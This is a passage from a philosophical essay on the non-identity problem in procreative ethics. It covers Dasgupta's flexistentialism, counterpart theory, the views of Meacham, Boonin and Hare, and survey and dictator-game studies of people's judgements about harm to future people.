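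The story shows only that a community can speak truly when it says that a child would not have existed, and still be wrong to treat this as an excuse. It does not show that we make the same mistake when we talk about eggs and sperm, and the cases clearly differ. The same embryo was in Sabita's womb before and after breakfast, so there is an ordinary biological reason to say that the mould injured something, whereas no embryo exists both before and after Ann's parents decide whether to wait. Someone who thinks that origins matter can therefore say that Sabita's neighbours, unlike us, draw the line in the wrong place.

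### What flexistentialism says

Dasgupta uses "flexistentialism" for the view that the entity that matters morally would have existed even with different origins. The view denies that origins are essential, but it also needs an individuating property, which settles which thing something is because nothing else could have had it. Being human may be essential to Ann, but it does not individuate her, since billions of others are human too.

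An entity whose origins are not essential to it could have existed without them, but it does not follow that it would have existed if the couple had waited. For that, something about Beth has to determine that the entity is where she is. If being the couple's first child is an individuating property, then the entity that has it in Ann's case also has it in Beth's case, and so exists either way.

"The couple's first child" doesn't quite pick out the entity that matters, though. Suppose that two years before Ann, the couple could have had a son, Omar, with a welfare level of 3, and then had Ann from the same egg and sperm as before, with her usual 5. If the entity that matters were whoever is the couple's first child, it would have been in Omar's body and had 3 instead of 5. Having Omar would then have harmed it, although Ann would have been alive and exactly as well off. A better candidate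 would be in the body of whichever child came from Ann's egg and sperm, and would depend on her place in the family only if no child came from them. According to unlimited essentialism, such an entity exists, but so does one for every other rule we might write down, so the metaphysics gives no reason to choose this rule.

### A different father, two couples and Wanda

Flexistentialism has no special difficulty with Parfit's 14-year-old girl. If she waits and has a child with another man, an entity that would have been her first child either way can still exist in both outcomes. The view does not rely on similarity of genes or upbringing, which limited the proposals of Williams and Cooper.

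Dasgupta's laboratory case removes the mother as well. A laboratory can combine the egg and sperm of a Spanish couple or those of a Chinese couple. The Spanish couple's child would have a welfare level of 5, and the Chinese couple's child would have 10. The two possible children share no recent ancestors. If what matters would have existed either way, the only connection between its two possible lives is that both would result from the same choice in the same laboratory.

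Many people who are willing to treat Ann and Beth as one child for moral purposes will hesitate here. Their hesitation may depend on who would raise the child. If one woman will carry and raise whichever child results, either child would have the same place in her family. If each child would go to its own genetic parents, choosing the Spanish couple's gametes looks more like helping one couple instead of another than like giving a child a poor start.

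The hardest case is Wanda, who is born 300 years after we fail to conserve resources. Her life is worse than people's lives would have been if we had conserved them, but in that outcome nobody with her parents or grandparents would have existed. A flexistentialist says that what matters in Wanda's case would still have existed, with other ancestors and a better life, so she has a complaint against us.

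But nothing about Wanda favours any particular stranger who would have lived under conservation as the occupant of her place, whereas in Ann's case the family leaves only one candidate. One entity is in Wanda's place if we deplete resources and in a contented farmer's place if we conserve them. Another is also in Wanda's place if we deplete them, but in the place of the unhappiest person alive if we conserve them. Depletion is bad for the first entity and may be good for the second.

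A stranger consequence follows when the two futures contain different numbers of people. Suppose that depletion leads to Wanda and two others, each with a welfare level of 4, and conservation leads to only two people, each with 10. There are two possibilities:

- One of the three people under depletion contains nothing morally important that would have existed under conservation. That person has no complaint, though she lives just as the others do and nothing about her explains the difference.
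- Two of the entities that matter, which have separate bodies under depletion, would have shared one body under conservation. We then have to decide whether that person's 10 counts once or twice.

Meacham's theory accepts something like the first possibility, since it leaves surplus people without counterparts. In his theory this is part of a rule for calculating harm, but for a flexistentialist it is a fact about what would have existed, and it seems odd for such a fact to depend on how many other people there would have been. The second possibility is coherent on unlimited essentialism, because things that are separate in one outcome can coincide in another. But if the 10 counts twice, two people at 10 have a total of 30, and we could no longer tell how many lives matter by counting people.

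### From the wrongness of the choice to what exists

Dasgupta gives several arguments that the flexible entity is the one that matters. One is the argument from wrongness, whose premises are the first three of the four claims and whose conclusion is that the choice was bad for something that would have existed if the couple had waited.

The argument is valid, but philosophers who already reject one of those claims, as Heyd, Parfit and Harman do, need not accept its conclusion. It also moves from claims about what we ought to do to a claim about what would have existed, which many philosophers consider backwards. But unlimited essentialism makes this step more modest. On that view, there is already both an entity tied to its origins and one that could have had other origins, and the moral premises are needed only to show which of them matters.

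The argument from badness does not use the person-affecting principle. It starts from the judgement that conceiving now was bad for the child, and adds only that an act is bad for someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been. This could persuade even someone who believes in impersonal value. Such a person thinks that some acts are wrong without being bad for anyone, but may still think that this one was bad for Ann.

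The drawback is that Dasgupta's account has a less secure starting point. Most people agree that the couple should have waited, but when they hear how conception works, they tend to withdraw the judgement that the choice was bad for Ann. Dasgupta's account suggests that they do so because biology makes them think of the wrong entity. That would explain their change of mind, but only someone who already accepts that there is another entity to think about can use this explanation.

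### Conceiving now and injuring a foetus

The argument from moral equivalence compares conceiving now with injuring a foetus. Suppose Nadia conceives now for a small convenience and has a child with a welfare level of 5, when she could have waited and had one with a level of 10. Priya waits and conceives a child who would have had a level of 10, but she takes a drug during pregnancy for an equally small convenience, and it reduces her child's welfare to 5. If the two women's choices are equally bad, and Priya's is bad because it harmed her child, the simplest explanation is that Nadia's choice harmed her child too.

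Anyone who accepts Parfit's No-Difference View agrees that the choices are equally bad. But Parfit drew the opposite conclusion from this. If an act that harms nobody is just as objectionable as one that harms a child, harm may not be the reason for objecting to either. On the impersonal explanation, both choices are bad simply because a life at 5 has replaced a possible life at 10.

Dasgupta's explanation has an advantage here. Priya's child clearly has a complaint of her own, and it would be natural to think that this makes Priya's act worse than one that merely leads to a lower total. Someone who accepts the impersonal explanation can treat the two acts as equally bad only by giving the complaint no extra weight. A flexistentialist can give it full weight and still treat them as equally bad, because Nadia's child has a complaint too.

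Still, the argument supports flexistentialism only if we also assume that the entity whose egg and sperm are essential to it has no moral importance of its own. Priya's drug is bad for both that entity and the flexible one, since both would have existed and been healthy without the drug. Nadia's choice is bad only for the flexible entity. If both entities mattered, Priya would have harmed more things that matter, and her choice would be worse than Nadia's.

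### What Ann can coherently wish

Ann might say, "I wish my parents had waited, because I would have had a better life." She is not wishing that she had never been born, or wishing on behalf of some other girl. According to the argument from coherent wishes, her wish makes sense. If so, whatever she has in mind when she thinks about her own interests would have existed if her parents had waited.

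Dasgupta aims the argument at philosophers who, like Velleman in *Persons in Prospect*, try to explain what is wrong with the choice without comparing Ann's life with one she could have had. These philosophers can say that Ann's parents wronged her. They have more trouble explaining why she should wish, for her own sake, that her parents had acted differently, since on their view acting differently would have given her nothing.

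The abstract of Frederique Janssen-Lauret's "Anti-essentialism, modal relativity, and alternative material-origin counterfactuals" (2021), reproduced on PhilArchive, holds that patients and doctors often make claims which imply that we might have had different gametes, and that these claims seem true and coherent. Maung (2020), in *Epistemic Possibility and the Necessity of Origin*, gives the example of Billy. His mother has polycystic kidney disease, which appears in middle adulthood and which each of her children has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting. Billy tests positive and wonders how his life would have gone if the test had been negative. But a negative result would have meant that he came from a different egg, which could not have happened if our origins are essential to us.

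Maung agrees that Billy makes sense, but explains this without any flexible entity, by distinguishing what could have happened from what could turn out to be true, for all that reasoning alone can show. Water is H₂O, and many philosophers think that it could not have been anything else. But chemists had to discover this, and we can imagine their experiments showing that the liquid in our lakes and rivers was some other substance. Similarly, Billy can imagine that he, the subject of these very experiences, turns out to have come from another egg. He can say that his life would have been better if he had grown from a different egg, and still add that anyone who grew from a different egg would have been someone else, because the first remark is about what might have turned out to be true and the second is about what could have happened.

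If this is right, the coherence of Ann's wish does not show that anything would have existed in her place if her parents had waited. Maung also concedes that it is far from clear whether such imagined possibilities can support a claim of harm. Billy can judge that his life would be better in the situation he imagines, but it does not follow that anyone has harmed him.

The explanation fits Billy best before he opens the envelope, when he doesn't know which egg he came from and hopes to learn that it was a healthy one. Afterwards he knows, and his hope has become regret. Regret is normally about what would have happened if something had gone differently. When Ann wishes that her parents had waited, she knows that they didn't, so she isn't imagining that she might turn out to be a child they conceived a month later. A defender of Dasgupta can therefore say that Maung has explained a different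 thought from the one that needs explaining.

Both explanations also face the problem that people can coherently wish for almost anything. Maung mentions young people who speculate about what they would have done with the opportunities of the post-war generation, and the Beyoncé song "If I Were a Boy". A woman may wish that she had been born a medieval princess. If a coherent wish showed that what matters would have existed in the situation it describes, then what matters in her case could have been a medieval princess. On unlimited essentialism, some entity in her place could have been one, but nobody thinks this gives her a complaint against her parents. So coherent wishes may show that our thoughts about ourselves are not tied to one egg and one sperm, but they do not show how different from our actual origins an alternative can be and still ground a complaint.

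### Self-interest and compensation

Dasgupta uses the same considerations to object to the de dicto reply. Hare can agree that conceiving now was worse for "the couple's first child". The objection from self-interest is that this gives Ann no reason to regret the choice for her own sake. The objection from compensation is that it gives her no claim to compensation, although a child whose parents knowingly gave her an avoidable impairment seems to have one.

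An example about an opera company illustrates both objections. The company turns away a famous soprano and hires Maria for half the fee. Its leading soprano now earns less than its leading soprano would have earned if it had hired the star. But Maria has no selfish reason to wish that the company had hired the star, since Maria would then have earned nothing, and the company does not owe her the other half of the star's fee.

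Defenders of de dicto harm can reply that they were only explaining why the parents should have waited, which doesn't require Ann to have a claim afterwards. Courts that reject wrongful life suits reach much the same result. The defenders' position is consistent, but it leaves Ann without the complaint that made a person-affecting reply attractive.

They can also deny that Maria's case is like Ann's. The company had no duty to see that its leading soprano was well paid, but parents have a duty to see that their child starts life well, whichever child that is. Suppose a donor had left a fund to pay the leading soprano, whoever she was, and the manager had stolen half of it. Maria could then demand the missing money, even if the company would have hired the star had the fund been intact, because an entitlement that belongs to a role can pass to whoever fills it. Haramia's account of parental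 responsibility could support a similar claim for Ann.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Maria could have received the whole fund after the company hired her, whereas Ann could never have received the good health that her parents might have given a first child. Her role may entitle her to money for treatment or support, because parents owe that to any child with an impairment. It is harder to see how her role could entitle her to the difference between 5 and 10 when no child with her origins could have had 10.

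For a flexistentialist, compensation works in the ordinary way. Something in Ann's place has 5 and would have had 10, so her parents owe it enough to make up the loss. They can pay it only by paying Ann, which harmlessly benefits everything else in her place too. But the thing they owe may not be Ann herself. If "Ann" names a thing that could not have come from a different egg and sperm, she receives the payment for a loss that something else suffered.

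### Which member of the crowd matters

Not everything in Ann's place can matter morally. If there is no limit on which things are there, one of them would have been the healthy baby next door if Ann's parents had waited, and another would have been a miserable child in another country. Almost any act would then be bad for one of these things and good for another. Dasgupta must therefore say that only one or a few of them matter morally, and a critic will ask why the others do not.

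Mark Johnston has raised a similar problem about time. Some theories imply that each of us shares her body with personites, which are like persons but exist for only part of a person's life. If personites matter morally, it seems wrong to take on a gruelling task now for later benefits, because many of the personites that do the work will not be there to enjoy the reward. Dasgupta's term for the entities in a person's place, "person-likes", comes from this debate. The debate continues in Noonan's *The personite problem remains* (2025), which answers a recent attempt to dissolve the problem.

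Dorr and Hawthorne (2024), in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, accept that many other things share a person's place, but argue that only the person has moral status. Johnston assumes that a personite can be exactly like some possible person in every intrinsic respect, meaning every respect that doesn't depend on its surroundings. It would then be arbitrary to say that the person matters and the personite does not. Dorr and Hawthorne reply that being a particular thing is an intrinsic property. Plausibly, a thing that is not a person could not have been one without changing intrinsically. If so, persons differ intrinsically from the things that coincide with them, and only persons need matter. They also hold that nothing else in a person's place thinks or feels.

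They are not writing about non-identity, but their view would make Dasgupta's much less attractive. If only the person matters, flexistentialism has to be a claim about persons, and it is true only if Ann herself could have had other origins, which Kripke denies. If Kripke is right, the couple's choice was bad only for something with no mind, and it is hard to see why that should trouble anyone. A flexistentialist who agrees with Kripke about the person, and holds that something else suffers the loss, has to reject the view that only persons matter.

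Dorr and Hawthorne themselves consider something like the following reply to be the best argument on the other side. The members of the crowd are so alike, and usage is so imprecise, that the word "person" could easily have referred to something slightly different. If only one of them deserves love and respect, it is suspiciously lucky that our word and our attitudes pick it out. Dorr and Hawthorne avoid relying on such luck by holding that our words refer to many candidates at once, and that the words for love, respect and moral status vary along with them.

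Dorr and Hawthorne also imagine speakers who use "person" so that nobody can survive a coma. When we would say that a woman woke up, these speakers would say that a new person had come into being. Their community is much like Sabita's. Dorr and Hawthorne think it might not be so bad to say that its members love and respect the wrong things. That matches Dasgupta's view of the strange community, but it leaves open whether our own talk of eggs and sperm is equally misguided.

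Michael Longenecker's "Conventionalism about Persons and the Nonidentity Problem" (2023; abstract on PhilPeople) gives a community's attitudes a larger role. It defends Origin Conventionalism, the view that which facts about your origins are essential to you depends partly on people's attitudes towards persons. Longenecker offers this as a solution to the non-identity problem because, on this view, a person could have come from a different egg and sperm if people had suitable attitudes.

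Sabita's case is a hard test for such a view. If her neighbours' attitudes made breakfast essential to their children, her excuse would be good. But Longenecker says only that attitudes partly determine what is essential, so some limit may rule out breakfast. Dasgupta avoids this difficulty because, on his view, a community's habits can determine what its words refer to but not which of the things in a child's place matters.

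Kahn offers a more direct challenge by examining philosophers' defences, from genetics and from gametes, of the claim that nobody could have had different parents. If none of those defences works, persons may be flexible enough themselves, so there is less need for a more flexible entity. But, as with Wrigley's proposal, that would not show that Ann would have existed if her parents had waited.

### The same argument without the crowd

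Readers who doubt that so many things coincide can restate the proposal in terms of counterparts. On Lewis's theory, the statue and the lump can be a single thing. When we call it a statue, its counterparts are things with a similar shape, so "it could have survived being squashed" is false. When we call it a lump, its counterparts are things made from the same clay, so the same sentence is true. Lewis's theory uses several ways of comparing one thing with others, while unlimited essentialism uses several things.

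In the same way, there is only one child in Ann's place. Beth is her counterpart under flexible relations but not under one based on origins. The question becomes which counterpart relation matters morally, rather than which entity does, and flexistentialism becomes the claim that it is one of the flexible relations. Sabita's neighbours use a relation that requires the same breakfast. Their claims about their children are true under that relation, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether Sabita harmed her daughter.

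This restatement differs from Lewis's own view, on which Ann's parents could seem to gain a defence by talking about sperm. On the restated view, such talk changes the meaning of "Ann would not have existed" and makes it true, but it does not change which relation matters for harm. The parents' excuse therefore remains a bad one, as Sabita's does.

Dropping the crowd also solves some problems it created. Ann herself thinks, regrets and receives compensation, so nobody has to explain why a companion in her place has a better claim to the money. The difference in numbers also doesn't force a choice between leaving somebody out and putting two important things in one body, because Lewis lets two people share a counterpart. All three people in Wanda's future can therefore have a counterpart at 10, even though conservation would have produced only two people.

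Dasgupta's arguments give reasons to prefer a relation that ignores origins, but many relations do that, and we still need a way to choose among them. A relation that pairs Ann with the healthy baby next door is as easy to define as one that pairs her with Beth. Meacham's rule selects a relation, but it pairs people who may have nothing in common, whereas the wishes Dasgupta appeals to usually keep a great deal fixed. When Billy imagines a life without kidney disease, he imagines keeping his own family, friends and character. Such wishes support pairing Ann with Beth much better than they support pairing Wanda with a stranger.

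The restatement also loses an advantage of coincident entities. With them, the very thing that has 5 in Ann's place would have had 10 in Beth's, so nobody can object that the better life belongs to someone else. With counterparts, Beth's better life is relevant to Ann only because Beth is her counterpart, so Kripke's objection about Humphrey applies again. Philosophers who reject counterpart theory must either accept a great many coincident things or find another way to explain what Ann has lost.

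## What people judge about the cases, and whether those judgements can be trusted

The theories so far all start from judgements about cases like Ann's, but not from the same ones. Three judgements are easy to run together:

- The judgement of wrongness is that Ann's parents should have waited.
- The judgement of harm is that conceiving now was bad for Ann.
- The judgement of identity is that a child from a different egg and sperm would have been someone else.

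| Theory | Wrongness | Harm | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal value | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Heyd | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Harman | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hare's comparison of roles | Accepts | Accepts only for "the first child" | Accepts |
| Wrigley's counterparts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Dasgupta | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, but not for the entity that matters |

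Meacham rejects the judgement of identity on one reading of his rule. On the other reading, he can accept it and still measure Ann's loss by comparing her with Beth. Almost everyone in the table accepts the judgement of wrongness, so public agreement with it would not favour counterparts over impersonal value. It would help more to know whether people think Ann herself lost something, and whether they think of Beth as the child Ann would have been.

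### Surveys about harm and wrongness

*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of readers of the online magazine *Aeon*. Of the 1,313 people who started, 763 finished. They were not typical of the public, since half had a graduate degree, 47 per cent had studied philosophy at university and 20 per cent had already read about the non-identity problem.

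The main question was a real-life version of Parfit's medical programmes. Mosquitoes spread the Zika virus, which can damage the brain of a foetus. A government could pay for mosquito repellent, which protects the children women are already going to have, or for contraception, which lets women put off pregnancy and have different children later. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer contraception) to 7 (strongly prefer repellent), the average answer was 4.26, and it rose to 4.40 after the researchers explained the non-identity problem. The increase was statistically significant but small, and came mostly from people who switched from preferring contraception to having no preference.

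When explaining their second answer, 135 people mentioned non-identity. Of these, 116 said it had made no difference to their choice, 5 said it had made some, and 14 said it had decided the matter. Others gave different reasons. Many who favoured repellent thought that contraception would restrict women's freedom, and some people on each side thought their own choice would work better, although the researchers had told them that both were equally effective. The comparison also has a flaw that the same team had pointed out two years earlier. Spraying insecticide or putting on repellent can change when couples conceive, so mosquito control, like contraception, may change who is born.

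A clearer test would compare editing an embryo's genes with selecting a different embryo. Editing could cure the child the parents were going to have, while selection would give them a different child. Doolabh and colleagues asked only about selection. In their case, a couple have two embryos and a test could detect a condition. Averaged over three conditions, 41 per cent wanted doctors only to tell the couple about the test, and 26 per cent wanted doctors to carry it out and advise against implanting an affected embryo. These answers reflect views about parents' freedom and about which child should exist.

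The *Aeon* readers also judged two of Parfit's cases on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). They had already read the explanation of non-identity.

| Statement | 14-year-old girl | Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| The choice was wrong | 4.05 | 2.53 |
| It was harmful | 3.95 | 2.37 |
| The people affected could blame those who chose | 3.74 | 2.11 |

These readers were evenly divided about the girl's choice, which philosophers usually present as clearly wrong. Most of them condemned Depletion, and they agreed even more strongly that it was harmful than that it was wrong. Someone who objected to Depletion only on impersonal grounds would call it wrong but harmless, so impersonal value doesn't seem to explain most of these answers.

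Doolabh and colleagues conclude that many respondents either misunderstood the problem or, like Harman, did not think that harming someone requires making her worse off. But respondents may instead have paired future people as counterparts, or compared "future generations" de dicto, as Hare compares accident victims. Or they may have been thinking of pollution that would hurt people already alive. The question about blame is also ambiguous, because "the child could blame her" may mean only that he might well do so.

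Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2017) describe the team's earlier survey in *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*. Its 93 respondents, nearly all from the United States, judged the 14-year-old girl's choice wrong (3.24 on average) and harmful to her child (2.95). The researchers also report that most respondents thought the child could blame her, but the average they give, 4.87, is on the other side of the midpoint. Either the scale ran the other way for that question or the summary is mistaken. Explaining non-identity did not significantly change these respondents' preferences about Zika.

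### Experiments with money

People can condemn Depletion in a survey without giving anything up. In *No harm done?*, Kopec and Bruner tested whether people behave differently when their choice determines who is affected. They used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another person.

In the standard version, 177 American players could each share a dollar with one recipient. In the second version, 176 players each had eleven potential recipients, one for each possible gift from nothing to a dollar in steps of 10 cents. A player who gave 20 cents gave it to the person assigned to that amount, and the other ten never learned about the game. The person who received 20 cents could not complain that she might have had 50, because a player who gave 50 cents would have given it to someone else. Ann is in a similar position, because if her parents had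 waited, they would have given the better life to Beth.

| | One recipient | Recipient depends on the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 23.8 cents | 15.5 cents |
| Players who gave nothing | 32% | 45% |
| Participants who thought giving nothing does harm | 45% | 19% |

Kopec and Bruner conclude that many people see a moral difference when a choice affects who is involved, contrary to Parfit's No-Difference View. They had expected this because many of their students saw such a difference and so could not understand why the problem was a puzzle.

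In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) suspected that the number of potential recipients explained the result. People tend to be less generous when more people are in need, and a player who cares about equality may not want to single out one person from eleven. So they added a third version, again with eleven potential recipients, in which the researchers drew one at random after the player had decided how much to give. They analysed the choices of 814 Americans, each of whom played all three versions in random order.

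In each person's first game, average gifts did not differ significantly between the versions. Over all three games, people gave 1.1 cents less than in the standard version when the recipient was random, and 1.4 cents less when the recipient depended on the gift. The difference between those two figures was not significant, so most of the small drop seems to come from having more potential recipients. However, equal splits were significantly rarer, by 2.5 percentage points, when the recipient depended on the gift than when the recipient was random. A minority may therefore care about identity, even though this hardly affects the average gift.

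The same participants read that depleting resources would cause different people to be born, and most still agreed that it would harm future generations. After reading a summary of the non-identity problem, even more agreed that we can harm future generations. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota take this as support for the No-Difference View, but that view is about how strong the objection to Depletion is, not just whether Depletion does harm. To test it, researchers could tell one group that the same people will exist under either policy and another that who exists will depend on the policy, then compare how strongly each group objects.

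The games are also limited, as both teams recognise, because every potential recipient already exists. Players may care about the ten people who get nothing, but if Beth's parents conceive Ann instead, there is no Beth to miss out. The games cannot test Meacham's rule for pairing future people either, because that rule compares each person already alive with herself.

### Whether people see one child or two

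None of these four studies examined whether people regard the two possible children as the same child. Respondents in the 2017 survey even read a story that gave them the answer. In it, the girl had a son, James, but would have had "a different child", Jane, if she had waited.

So these studies don't yet show whether ordinary people think of Beth as the child Ann would have been. This matters more to some philosophers than to others. If Kripke is right that a person could not have come from another egg and sperm, a survey could only show how many people believe it. But if Lewis is right, what people have in mind when they speak of Ann helps to determine who counts as her counterpart, so their answers would be evidence about whether sentences like "Ann would have been healthy" are true in their conversations. Their answers would also be directly relevant on Longenecker's view, which holds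 that people's attitudes help to fix what is essential to a person.

In a simple study, researchers could describe the couple to one group without mentioning eggs or sperm and without calling the children different. They could then ask whether Ann would have been born healthy if her parents had waited, or would never have been born. A second group could answer the same question after a short biology lesson. If Lewis is right about how context works, more people in the second group should say that Ann would never have been born. The researchers could also vary the length of the delay and the identity of the father to find out when people stop regarding the child as the same one.

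Some philosophers think the answer would not help counterpart theorists much. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) argues that virtually everyone who thinks a choice like the couple's is wrong would still think so if they assumed that the healthy child would be a different person. A theory on which that assumption is false cannot explain why the choice would be wrong if the assumption were true. Boonin therefore finds Hare's reply more promising, since Hare agrees that there are two possible children.

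The 2017 survey gives this some support, because its respondents read that the later child would be different and still tended to call the girl's choice wrong. The objection is serious for Wrigley, whose explanation of the wrong depends on Beth being the child Ann would have been. A follower of Lewis might reply that people think about biology when they agree that the children are different and about the family when they judge the choice. But it is harder to believe that they switch like this within a single thought, such as "It would be wrong even if she were a different child." Meacham avoids the objection on his second reading, which lets him accept that Beth is someone else.

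### Boonin's explanation of the judgement of wrongness

Boonin thinks Ann's parents did nothing wrong, and he attributes the contrary judgement to habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a poor quality of life usually means that someone has been made worse off, and we find it hard to keep "present before our mind's eye" that it doesn't mean this in these cases. He expects us to feel more comfortable giving up the judgement once we notice the confusion.

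The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still condemn Depletion. This counts against Boonin but doesn't refute him, because some illusions persist after we understand them. Two equal lines, for example, can still look unequal after we have measured them. These philosophers may also be an unusual group, since students who see no puzzle in the problem, like some of Kopec and Bruner's, are unlikely to spend their careers on it.

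The survey of *Aeon* readers provides a little evidence on this point. Those who had read about the non-identity problem before were slightly more likely to deny that Depletion would harm people or that future generations could blame us for it. Doolabh and colleagues mention no similar link between having read about the problem and judging Depletion wrong. We would expect this pattern if understanding the problem made people less inclined to judge Depletion harmful but no less inclined to judge it wrong. However, the correlations were tiny (about 0.1), and people who choose to read about moral philosophy may differ from others in many ways.

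Boonin's explanation also casts doubt on a principle he wants to keep. In ordinary life, a wrong act nearly always leaves somebody worse off, so the same habit could explain why the person-affecting principle seems obvious. In a review of Boonin's 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, Milano points out that Boonin's defence of the parents relies on the person-affecting intuition and may not persuade consequentialists who reject it. If everyday experience can mislead us about unusual cases, Boonin needs a further reason for trusting the principle but not the judgement about Ann's parents.

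Boonin offers another argument, which Gardner sets out in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, her review of his book. He claims that it isn't wrong to conceive a blind child if the only alternative is to have no child, and that it isn't wrong to have no child if the only alternative is to conceive a sighted child. He then uses a principle of transitivity to conclude that it isn't wrong to conceive a blind child instead of a sighted one.

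Gardner replies that an act can be permissible even though there is a moral reason against it. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a drowning child, but not in order to shop online. Similarly, there may be a reason against conceiving a blind child that is outweighed when this is a woman's only chance to be a parent. She lacks that justification if she could have a sighted child by waiting two months.

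Graham's case of a lake full of crocodiles, where you lose a leg in any rescue, raises a different difficulty. You may save one person rather than nobody, and presumably you may save nobody rather than two, but you may not save one rather than two. So anyone who uses a principle of transitivity to support Boonin's conclusion has to explain why it doesn't apply to this case.

### Habits of comparison

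Meacham also explains the judgement of harm using his suggestion that we pair up as many people as we can. If the 14-year-old girl's two possible children are not counterparts, it is puzzling that we so readily object that by waiting she could give "him" a better start. Meacham thinks this objection sounds as if it is about one particular child, though he considers the possibility that it is de dicto.

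The wording is weak evidence that people pair strangers. A football fan may say, "If the club had signed a different goalkeeper, he would have let in fewer goals," without supposing that the two goalkeepers are the same man. If people don't pair strangers, there is one less reason to think that Meacham's rule captures how we already make moral judgements.

Boonin and Meacham both think we tend to treat Ann as though she had lost something. Boonin thinks this is a mistake about an unusual case, while Meacham thinks it comes from a way of comparing outcomes that moral theory should adopt. Experiments could help show which account of our thinking is more accurate.

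In one experiment, participants could consider a choice between creating one person with a welfare level of 10 and creating two people, one at 10 and one at 5. If low welfare is enough to suggest a loss, as on Boonin's account, participants should tend to think that the person at 5 has been made worse off. If people compare outcomes as Meacham's rule does, they should match the person at 10 in one outcome with the person at 10 in the other, and see no loss for the person at 5. The same participants could then consider a choice between creating one person at 5 and creating one person at 10, where both accounts predict that people will see a loss.

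Another experiment could vary how people learn about the outcomes. Some participants would read only about Ann's life and her impairment, and others would read about her life alongside Beth's. Meacham's explanation predicts a much stronger sense of loss in the second group, because only they have somebody to pair with Ann. Boonin's predicts a sense of loss in both groups, and predicts that it will weaken if participants first have to explain in their own words why Ann could not have had a better life.

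Neither experiment would rule out a simpler explanation, that people prefer better lives to worse ones, whoever lives them. To rule it out, researchers could ask about the choice between creating ten people at welfare level 100 and creating a billion at 99, where Meacham's rule forbids creating the billion. If most people are willing to create the billion, and do not think any of them would have a complaint, they are probably not pairing people the way he suggests.

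## Whether counterpart solutions assume what they set out to prove

Counterpart relations are supposed to explain why Ann's parents should have waited. If waiting would have given Ann Beth's life, then conceiving when they did was bad for Ann. But defenders of counterparts often also start from the judgement that the couple should have waited, and choose a way of pairing people that supports it. A critic can reasonably ask whether a pairing chosen this way explains anything. Defenders similarly complain that their critics take it for granted that Beth would have been someone other than Ann.

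### When starting from the conclusion is a fault

An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that its opponents would have no reason to accept unless they already accepted its conclusion, so whether it does depends on who the opponents are. In 2014 Boonin argued that even if a mother must minimise the harm to her child, whichever child she has, she can do this by having either the impaired child or the healthy one. Janet Malek objected that this assumes that the two are different children. Boonin replied that it does, but that he was arguing against Hare, who assumes the same thing. The argument would beg the question against Wrigley, who denies that they are different children.

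Being ad hoc is a different fault. A theory is ad hoc if part of it has nothing in its favour except that it removes a difficulty. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unseen planet beyond it. They had invented the planet to fit the irregularities, but the supposition also let them work out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A similar supposition about Mercury led astronomers to look for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

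Two beliefs can also support each other harmlessly when each has evidence of its own. In a crossword, two crossing words each make the other more likely to be right, and each also has its own clue. Without the clues, interlocking words would prove very little.

What an argument may assume also depends on its purpose. An argument meant to convince Heyd, who thinks the couple did nothing wrong, cannot assume that they acted wrongly. But one meant only to show that the four claims about Ann are consistent may start from all four. One meant to explain why the choice was wrong may also assume that it was, as long as the explanation appeals to something other than the wrongness itself.

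### Meacham's three standards

Meacham openly uses moral verdicts to choose a counterpart relation. He proposes three standards for a relation that we use in moral judgements:

- Stability: the relation should not change from one conversation to another.
- Plausible identifications: it should match our intuitive judgements about who is who in different outcomes.
- Plausible verdicts: it should give plausible results when we combine it with the correct moral theory.

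We can use these standards to compare his own rule with a relation that pairs people only if they come from the same egg and sperm.

| Standard | Same egg and sperm | Meacham's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Never changes | Never changes |
| Plausible identifications | Treats Ann and Beth as two children, as most people do when they think about conception | Pairs Ann with Beth, but also pairs strangers who have nothing in common |
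| Plausible verdicts, with the Harm Minimizing View | The couple may conceive now | The couple must wait |

Both relations are stable, and the one based on egg and sperm does at least as well on identifications, so the choice between them depends on their verdicts. Heyd would draw the opposite conclusion from the last row and prefer the relation on which the couple may conceive now, so Meacham's case for his rule begs the question against Heyd.

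But Meacham is answering Parfit's challenge to find a theory that solves the non-identity problem and three other problems, not trying to convert Heyd. He grants that some philosophers reject one or more of Parfit's requirements, and claims only that there is a strong case for them at first sight. For this purpose, he can treat the judgement about the couple as one that a good theory has to fit.

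Meacham admits that the standard of plausible verdicts is "tricky" to apply, because we can't judge a counterpart relation by its verdicts without the right moral theory, or a moral theory by its verdicts without the right relation. He proposes judging the two as a pair, which is reasonable if there are enough cases to test the pair against.

There would be too few if we could choose a new relation for each case. In the example where Depletion leads to people at 2 and 8, and Conservation to others at 3 and 12, somebody determined to defend Depletion could pair them like this:

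| Policy | People's levels | Their counterparts' levels | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 2 and 8 | No counterparts | 0 |
| Conservation | 3 and 12 | 8 and 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Lewis's theory allows this, because his counterpart relation need not be symmetric. With this relation, the Harm Minimizing View requires the community to choose Depletion, even though Conservation is better for both the worse-off and the better-off person. So a principle about harm can support almost any conclusion if the counterpart relation can be chosen freely.

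Meacham's four conditions apply to every choice, so he can't alter them when he dislikes a result. He needs saturation, the requirement to pair as many people as possible, to show that the couple should wait. The same requirement also forbids creating a vast population of barely worthwhile lives instead of a few excellent ones. The judgement that this would be wrong is separate from the judgement about the couple, so it gives saturation independent support.

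Other cases count against Saturation. It also forbids creating a billion people at 99 when the alternative is ten people at 100, and in Hutchinson's examples it helps make extinction compulsory even though every future life would be happy. Since the theory can go wrong so clearly, its success has not simply been assumed.

### Which parts look tailor-made

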